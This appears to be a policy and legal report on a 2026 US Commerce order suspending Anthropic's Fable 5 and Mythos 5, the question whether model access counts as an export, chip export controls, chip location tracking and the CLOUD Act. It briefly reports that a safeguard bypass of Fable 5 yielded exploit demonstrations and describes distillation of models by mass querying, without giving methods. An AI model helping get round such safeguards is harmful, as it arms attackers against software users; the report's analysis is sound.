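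The letter did not formally restrict Americans' access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and Lutnick had given it no grace period. The company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees and, as worded, foreign government testers. A developer that had already verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, but this would have required checking the identities of a very large number of people.

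Anthropic kept all the chips it rented and still had to pay its suppliers for them. It could run older models on those chips, but could not sell the product it had just launched.

### Eighteen days offline

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick on 14 June in support of Anthropic, and the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. Anthropic also repeated the Amazon test on other models. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

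If those results hold, the bypass gave foreign intelligence services nothing they didn't already have. The results come from the company with the most to gain from them, though the cybersecurity experts took its side. The government could also reply that the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report were irrelevant, because someone who had found one gap in Fable 5's safeguards might find a wider one. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Before the order, Anthropic conceded that no developer could make a model immune to such bypasses, and it expected that someone would eventually find a broad one.

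On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. He kept the right to change the list at any time. The model with fewer safeguards returned before the one with more because the government could choose who used it.

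Lutnick withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick signed the order, and found both extraordinarily strong.

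Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three conditions of the withdrawal. Anthropic had to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, objects that he set no criteria for restoring it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

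Anthropic's own list of promises is longer. It will give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help them test. Although the order took no compute from Anthropic, it ended with the company also promising to set aside "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

### Weak safeguards or retaliation

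The government said it acted because Fable 5's safeguards were too weak. It did not object to a safety policy, and no official is on record asking Anthropic to drop one in return for a licence. According to Sacks, the administration wanted more caution than Anthropic did, and the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic agreed in its statement that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said they should do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

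The June order therefore differs from the dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, but it shows what such an order can do to any developer, including one whose safety policy the government dislikes.

Whether retaliation played a part is disputed. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. He also quotes Hegseth, who responded to the order by saying that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation does not settle the matter, because it concerned the Pentagon's designation, and a different department issued the export order on different grounds.

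OpenAI's experience in the same month is evidence against a grudge. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of approved partners, because the government had asked it to. If Anthropic received a similar request and refused, its refusal would explain the harsher treatment. If officials approved the model and then raised their concern only on the day of the order, that explanation is much weaker. The answer depends largely on what officials told Anthropic in the days before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and the public accounts come from people with a side in the dispute.

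### The two legal grounds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers US export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Under the regulations, sending an item out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as a shipment to that person's home country. A laboratory in California can therefore export a design to France by showing it to a French colleague. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

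Lutnick's letter rested on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, which is part of the act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific item when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use the item.

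The military-intelligence rule fits the stated worry but is narrower than the order. It covers users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick required a licence for everyone who was not American. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground. The government might answer that intelligence officers hide their nationality when they sign up, so a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. That is a reasonable argument for checking users more closely, but it gives weaker support for treating all foreigners alike.

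BIS has used is-informed letters before, mostly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes this precedent, from which the directive differed only in scope.

In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice that Section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked whether models that remained unrestricted, including ones whose weights anyone can download, had the same capability.

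Commerce also had no existing category for an AI model. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed worldwide controls on the closed weights of certain advanced models (JD Supra, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, the administration had to impose controls on a model by private letter, and other developers had no published threshold for judging whether they might be next.

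### Whether using a model is an export

An order under these laws also requires something that counts as an export. A person who types a question into Claude sends text to a server and receives text back, but the weights do not move. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might control: the weights, dangerous outputs, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive them. Inside the United States, it would have mainly affected the foreign staff at Anthropic who handle them. Rozenshtein points out that these may include some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. A developer's promise to fix dangerous flaws quickly is less reliable if the government can bar some of the people who would fix them.

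It is harder to determine whether the regulations cover a model's outputs. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and they already cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such software might be controlled technology, and the model would clearly have released it to the user. But Lutnick's letter named two whole models and did not mention any category of answer. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary.

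The remaining theory, that access to the model is itself an export, is the broadest, and the shutdown depended on it. The argument against it starts with the meaning of "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that technology must actually be revealed to a foreigner, and that the potential to get at it is not enough. A Fable 5 user does not see the weights, source code or architecture, so a conversation with the model does not reveal its workings.

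In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also taken the view that giving foreign customers remote access to cloud software is not an export, provided they receive no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick signed his letter, and an industry had based its compliance rules on them.

The Harvard essay suggests a further defence, an exemption for software that its maker has already distributed widely. This defence is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because Anthropic would have to say that it had given the public its software, when its main point is that users never get the software.

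### The government's best reply

Commerce never had to defend the order in court, but it has a stronger case than the one Lutnick made. The older opinions dealt with programs that do a calculation for a customer and return the result, whereas a frontier model can return expertise. If a foreign user asks how to break into a power company's network and receives working code, the user has obtained technical information from an American server, and it hardly matters that the weights stayed there. Nobody can list the dangerous answers in advance, so officials might argue that they had to control all access until they trusted the filters.

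A second reply is based on distillation, in which a rival laboratory sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers part of the original model's ability without any theft of weights. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models this way, so it would find it hard to argue that its outputs reveal nothing about its technology.

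The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, but computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code. The regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports, so the mere possibility of laborious extraction has not been enough to count as a release.

This comparison is of limited help because it covers foreigners inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export. For users in other countries, the issue is whether the model's answers contain anything controlled. Distillation requires organised, large-scale querying, which a developer can limit and monitor. The risk of distillation gives Commerce a reason to control bulk access by suspected laboratories, but little reason to require a licence for an individual user, such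 as a lawyer in Toronto.

Commerce therefore has a strong case for controlling copies of the weights and an arguable one for controlling specific dangerous outputs. Requiring a licence for all foreign use depends on a reading of "release" that BIS's published advice contradicts. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the text of the letter became public, called the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. These legal doubts were of little help to Anthropic in June, because it had to obey first and faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong.

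### The lawsuit, the hearing and the bill

A customer, not Anthropic, took the question to court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*.

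Legion asked the court to cancel the order and sought a preliminary injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that Lutnick had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law. The sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion claimed that this protected Fable 5. But Lutnick had relied on the export act, which contains no such limit. Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act also faced an obstacle, because the export act exempts most decisions made under it from that law's rules on judicial review.

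The court never ruled because Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its lawyers noted on 31 July in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An order that Commerce can lift within three weeks is hard to test in court, since the harm that gives a customer the right to sue may end before a judge reaches the merits. Commerce can still use the access theory in another letter.

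In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended the order at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House about the model, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said it was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can issue an is-informed letter without their formal agreement.

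Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

Kessler suggested that the government's power to restrict models could also push other developers to show it their models before release. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which companies may do so up to 30 days before releasing a frontier model, and it disclaimed any compulsory licensing. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part.

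A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, could settle the legal question by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Its sponsors had in mind Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud, but the House text also covers software sold as an online service. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that this could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models.

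Critics of the June order treat the bill as proof that BIS lacks the power today. The bill supports their view but does not settle it, because one chamber may vote to clarify a power that an agency already has. Tang (2026) reported in mid-November, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, that the Senate was still working on its own proposals. BIS had meanwhile issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, but that rule concerns hardware and does not decide whether using a model is an export.

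### One model, trained in three ways

Suppose a developer runs a model like Fable 5 in a Norwegian data centre, and Commerce issues an order with the same wording as the June letter. The order's reach depends on where the developer trained the model and on the company's home country.

If an American company trained the model in the United States and copies the weights to Norway after the letter arrives, that is an export in the ordinary sense. The company needs a licence even if no customer ever uses the copy. The arguments about remote access do not help, because the whole model crosses the border. A developer that waits for a dispute with its government before moving its model abroad would therefore need that government's permission.

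The company is better placed if it copied the weights to Norway before the letter, but it is still restricted because the weights keep their American origin there. Sending them on to Sweden would be a reexport, and giving them to a Norwegian company would be an in-country transfer. Letting a Swedish engineer in Norway read them would be a deemed reexport, the equivalent abroad of showing them to the French colleague in California. The company could leave the copy where it is, but whether it could let foreign customers use it depends on the disputed theory of access.

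If the same American company trains the model in Norway from the start, the finished weights have never been in the United States, so leaving them in Norway is not an export. US export rules also cover some foreign-made items that contain or derive from controlled American technology, but it is uncertain whether they cover a model trained abroad with code from San Francisco. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have settled part of this by controlling some foreign-trained weights based on the chips used to produce them. If the company's engineers download a copy to California, that copy immediately falls under US export law, and their foreign colleagues there may need a licence to handle it.

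The US government has jurisdiction over the company even if it has none over the weights. US export law contains "U.S. persons" controls, which restrict what Americans and American firms may do abroad, including support for foreign military intelligence. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that BIS would have to rely on such controls to stop Chinese customers from renting chips in other countries. A second letter could use them to reach a model trained in Norway. The June order's wording may not cover this version, but its reasoning easily extends to it, and a company whose directors live in California would probably comply before finding out whether the order applies.

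In the third version, a Norwegian company trains the model in Norway with its own staff. No American technology leaves the United States when a customer in Oslo uses it, and there is no American developer to receive the letter. Commerce cannot rely on the theory that access is an export, because the model was never under US export law. That would change if the company kept a copy in Virginia to serve American customers, because the rules apply to anything on US soil. If it employed American engineers, the controls on persons would cover them. Otherwise the June order's reasoning does not apply to the company, and Washington's main remaining leverage over it is the chips in its data centre.

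## How chip export controls follow hardware abroad

Nearly every advanced AI chip that a Norwegian data centre could buy is subject to US export law before it leaves the factory and remains so in Norway, whether the developer using the data centre is Norwegian or American.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that an item "subject to" the regulations needs a licence only if a further provision requires one. US jurisdiction over a chip is in practice permanent, but whether the chip needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer, the planned use and current policy. Washington can change that policy with immediate effect by publishing a new rule.

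### One server from Taiwan to Norway

The Nvidia chips in a server bought for a site in Norway may never have been in the United States, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but the foundry TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The US government still claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology.

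The advanced computing version of the rule has a product test and a destination test. The product must be a controlled chip or computer that is made directly from listed US technology or software, or made in a foreign plant whose major equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. Nvidia designs its chips with American software and TSMC relies on American machines to make them, so they qualify on both grounds. The destination test covers "any location worldwide".

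BIS's guide for foreign companies, *What is a reexport?*, explains that a foreign-made product is usually exempt from the regulations if controlled US parts make up 25 per cent or less of its value. A Norwegian firm could not gain this exemption by building Nvidia's chips into its own cabinet, because the direct product rule sets no minimum share of US content.

Even the server's first delivery is a reexport, because it goes from Taiwan to another country outside the US. In December 2026 this delivery normally needs no US licence, unless the buyer's parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or the data centre is going to supply such companies with a lot of computing. Without a licence there are no licence conditions, so the buyer makes no special promises to the US government about guards, staff or tenants.

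If the buyer resells the server two years later, a sale to another Norwegian company is an in-country transfer and a sale to Sweden is a reexport. Under today's rules, neither would usually need a licence. A sale to a Singaporean company in Singapore would need one. A sale to the Oslo subsidiary of a Chinese company would too, because the requirement depends on where the parent has its headquarters. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 guidance, which is described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The seller therefore has to find out who owns the buyer and what the buyer wants the server for.

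Replacement parts for a server are subject to the export rules in force when they ship. If a board fails and Nvidia sends a new one from Taiwan, that shipment is a new reexport. An operator that bought its servers when exports to Norway needed no licence therefore has no right to spare parts on the same terms.

### Sales to friendly countries since 2025

US policy on selling these chips to allies has changed three times in less than two years. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered both chips and model weights. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, according to JD Supra, but had broad exceptions. Eighteen close allies, including Norway, could buy almost freely, while most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, faced limits on quantity. Sales to arms-embargoed countries remained largely prohibited. The rule's controls on weights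 applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Industry and allied governments had protested the rule. BIS promised a replacement but had not issued one by June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The old text stayed in the regulations for eighteen months while officials did not enforce it, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

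BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has governed these sales since 19 November. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights. In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

BIS kept one part of the Biden rule, the worldwide reach of the advanced computing direct product rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this a major development. The Trump administration has dropped the worldwide licence requirement but kept the jurisdiction it would need to bring one back.

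The table shows which sales of advanced chips need a licence as of December 2026. It draws on the November rule, the two law firms' accounts and, for China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

| Destination or buyer | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Norway and most other US allies | No, unless one of the last two rows applies |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for companies with US headquarters or a US parent, if the seller files reports |
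| Countries that BIS lists for security or missile concerns, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| China and Macau | Yes; BIS reviews Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case |
| A company with its headquarters or parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever it operates | Yes |
| A data centre anywhere that gives such companies a significant volume of computing | Yes, except for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops |

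BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that level, so the threshold covers even a modest AI data centre.

Because of the exemption for American companies, Anthropic could rent chips in Singapore on easier terms than a Singaporean developer could, even during a dispute with Washington. It would lose that advantage if it moved its headquarters out of the United States. The new requirement for Singapore does not appear to affect Volta, the Singaporean supplier of Anthropic's site in Norway, at that site, because it depends on where the chips go, not who sells the computing.

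Norway's place in the table could change, because the Commerce Secretary may add any country to the group of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS justifies the list by the risk that chips will be diverted to China, and adding Norway because the secretary disliked one tenant there would stretch that justification badly. But the export control act limits judicial review, so the legal obstacle to adding Norway is lower than the diplomatic one.

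When a chip export needs a licence, the US government can attach conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Because US law keeps the details of individual licences confidential, a developer that rented space from either company would be relying on a landlord whose obligations to the US government it might not be able to read.

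### What Washington can do about delivered chips

US officials can put pressure on the operator of a Norwegian data centre through the things it will need later. They cannot enter the data centre and shut down a server themselves, and Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch.

The November rule puts a new condition on machines already installed abroad, in data centres with Chinese customers. It narrows BIS's older advice that remote access is not an export, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Operators that supply significant computing to companies based in China have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later, even if it had no part in the original sale of the chips. Morrison Foerster consider some of the rule's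 claims about earlier deployments open to challenge. Even so, BIS could write a similar rule about a different kind of customer.

The quickest measure against a single site would be an "is-informed" letter to Nvidia, like the one Anthropic received about its models in June. The letter could require a licence for any further shipment to a named operator. Volta is due to finish handing over the Norwegian site by March 2027, so a letter this winter could stop any hardware that had not yet shipped.

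A refusal to supply spare parts works more slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. Even if all of those chips had been beyond repair, which is unlikely, the losses would have been about 6 per cent a year. An operator with a decent stock of spares could keep running for several years.

Software support falls under the same controls as the chips. An operator that lost this support could keep using the drivers and programs it had installed, but it would not get fixes for newly discovered security holes. This would matter most to a developer that has promised to guard its weights against foreign intelligence services.

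Commerce could also put the operator on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. According to BIS, the licence requirement usually covers everything subject to the regulations, including ordinary products that otherwise need no licence. The operator could lose American network equipment and business software along with its chips. The list is for foreign persons, so Commerce could not add Anthropic today, but it could add Anthropic's foreign landlord or a developer that had moved abroad to escape such pressure.

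Norwegian law or its own contracts might require a Norwegian operator to keep serving the developer. Under the US regulations, compliance does not cancel duties under foreign law, but the regulations provide no way to resolve the conflict. BIS can fine the operator or bar it from receiving US exports, so an operator that plans to buy another generation of chips has good reason to follow the US rules.

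Falling behind would probably hurt the developer more than breakdowns would. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, a site that held 1 per cent of the total and received no more chips would hold 0.3 per cent after a year and less than 0.1 per cent after two. Its developer could keep running existing models under its own usage limits, but would struggle to train a competitive new one.

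### What a location check can establish

The US government cannot enforce rules about where chips go unless it knows where they are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require tracking advanced AI chips after export, mainly to stop smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, lists the permitted methods: inspecting the facility, obtaining a statement from the company, or having the chip respond to a signal.

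In the usual design for the last method, a computer at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip uses a secret key to reply, which proves its identity. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers within five milliseconds therefore cannot be more than 750 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

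If a chip quickly answered a computer in Oslo, that would show the chip was not in China. It would not show which building the chip was in, or even that it was in Norway, because Stockholm and Copenhagen are also within 750 kilometres of Oslo. Using several computers in different places could narrow the area. But if someone extracted the chip's secret key, a device near those computers could answer in its place after the chip had left the country, and a chip that is switched off cannot answer. A chip's location also does not show who is using it over the internet or what they are running. Inspectors can see more, but only on the day they visit, and relying on a company's statement means trusting the company.

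The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could implement chip tracking, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Some of the technology needed for tracking may already exist. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) mentions Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which MIT Technology Review had asked the company about in October.

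The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026, but its chances had improved. Spying allegations involving Nvidia made tighter laws more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), and by mid-November the act was one of three chip bills that might go into the annual defence authorisation bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that three export-control bills needed to join the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The most prominent, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act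 is probably another of the three, given the November list.

Location reporting would show US officials which sites to name in a letter, and they could refuse new chips to any operator that stopped reporting. It would not let them switch off a server in Norway.

### Chips from other suppliers

Google and Amazon design the most practical substitutes for Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic already uses both. Google rates its Ironwood TPU at about 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second, close to the 4.5 quadrillion of Nvidia's B200, and Amazon rates its Trainium3 at about 2.5 quadrillion. Using them protects a developer from a shortage at Nvidia or a dispute with it, but not from the US government, because both suppliers are American and all of these chips are several times faster than the export rules' main performance threshold.

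Huawei is the only large chip designer that doesn't need Washington's goodwill. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) explain that Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia because it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful. Huawei plans to make each chip more powerful and to link far more of them into single systems. Its Atlas design connects 15,488 chips optically. Somala and Bye expect substantial progress by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict the improvements that matter most.

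Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI equipment, about twice the planned capacity of Anthropic's site in Norway. Yet it has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

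A European buyer could not count on getting Huawei's AI chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei has put off selling them worldwide because Chinese customers want more than it can make. A buyer who used them would still be subject to US law. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, with penalties that include prison and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The buyer would also need continued approval from Beijing, which has its own views on what AI models may say and do.

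Europe and Japan have no supplier of AI processors on a comparable scale. France's SiPearl and Japan's Fujitsu design processors for servers and supercomputers, but these are general-purpose chips, and both companies rely on TSMC to make them. Rapidus, a foundry backed by the Japanese government, plans to begin mass production in 2027 using a process developed with IBM, an American company. If any of them produced a chip fast enough to rival Nvidia's, the chip would probably also fall under the foreign direct product rule.

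A developer that commissioned its own chip would face another obstacle at the foundry. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make on their customers. These companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule makes it harder to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. If the Commerce Secretary added Norway to the list, Norwegian designers would therefore also find it harder to have their chips made at TSMC.

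### How far American leverage goes

The United States cannot run these controls alone. Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on them. American officials need both companies to comply and their governments to tolerate it. Neither government has an obvious interest in punishing a Norwegian data centre because its tenant will not let an American agency use a model for surveillance.

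The Dutch and Taiwanese governments have limited power to resist US export controls because their chip industries also depend on the United States. ASML gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from its subsidiary in San Diego. TSMC cannot run its factories without American equipment, and its most important customers include Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Either government could defy a US order, but its own industry would suffer much of the harm.

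Protests from allies helped to end the broad Diffusion Rule before BIS enforced it. The November rule may cause similar resentment, since it requires licences for Brazil and Singapore, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system. Each new demand gives foreign customers another reason to buy chips made without American technology. If Somala and Bye's forecast is right, such chips will not match Nvidia's before 2030, so a developer that fears a dispute in the next few years cannot plan on having them.

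Washington would face much less foreign opposition over a private letter about one Norwegian operator than over a worldwide rule. Norway would object, but most other allies would lose nothing, and some might never learn of the letter. The diplomatic pressure that helped defeat the Diffusion Rule would therefore do little to protect a single developer.

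## Data sovereignty law and orders that cross borders

Besides withholding chips, the US government can send an order to the company that controls the servers in a foreign data centre. It might demand copies of data, such as a customer's conversations with a model, or the model weights, which would let it run the model under its own rules. It might also tell the company to stop or change the service, for instance by removing a safeguard.

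Data sovereignty laws keep data under the law of a chosen country or limit foreign access to it. Most of them cover only orders for copies of data, because legislators were worried about foreign police and spies reading their citizens' emails. The other two kinds of order are a greater threat to an AI developer in a dispute with its home government. Even if European law kept American investigators from getting any conversation on a Norwegian server, Anthropic might still have to switch the model off.

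### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 a US court issued a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the law did not apply to data stored abroad. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress changed the law by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. Its main provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2713, requires companies that carry messages or provide remote computing to disclose communications and customer records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

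Under this test, a company can be made to produce data it has power over, wherever the server is. If an American cloud company can retrieve a file from its servers in Norway, it can be made to produce it. However, Congress did not define the three terms. Some federal courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it could do so in practice. *Defining the Scope of Possession, Custody, or Control* (2020) warns that some investigators may exploit the vagueness to demand more than the law allows, and that others may fall back on slow requests through treaties.

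The uncertainty matters most for groups of companies. An American parent that can give orders to its German subsidiary probably controls the subsidiary's data. A German company with a sales office in New York is a harder case. The law firm HSF Kramer's *US DOJ Issues White Paper Addressing CLOUD Act* (2019) points out that a US court must first have personal jurisdiction over a foreign company. Bitdeer, the Singapore-based company that runs Anthropic's Norwegian site, lists its shares in New York and operates sites in the United States, so American courts could claim jurisdiction over it.

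The US government considers the act much less aggressive than its critics do. *Justice Department Announces Publication of White Paper on the CLOUD Act* argues that Congress only wrote down what had been law and practice before the Microsoft ruling. It adds that an international convention on cybercrime requires its members to have the same power over companies in their territory. The EU weakened its own grounds for complaint in 2023, when it adopted a regulation that lets prosecutors demand evidence from companies offering services in the EU, wherever they keep the data.

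The CLOUD Act might reach model weights indirectly. US law gives files that a customer sends to a cloud company for storage or processing much the same protection as messages, and investigators can demand them by similar means. If Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on Amazon's servers, a prosecutor with a warrant could perhaps obtain them from Amazon. But the prosecutor would have to persuade a judge that the weights were evidence of a crime, and would receive them for an investigation, not to run the model for the army. Officials who wanted to use the weights would more likely try to compel Anthropic itself, perhaps under the Defense Production Act. The CLOUD Act gives officials no power to stop or alter a service.

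### Section 702

Intelligence agencies have had a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It let them target non-Americans believed to be abroad without a court order for each person, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. A special court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government then directed communications companies to help. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In 2024 Congress extended the duty to help to many companies that merely have access to equipment for sending or storing communications, which probably includes some data-centre operators.

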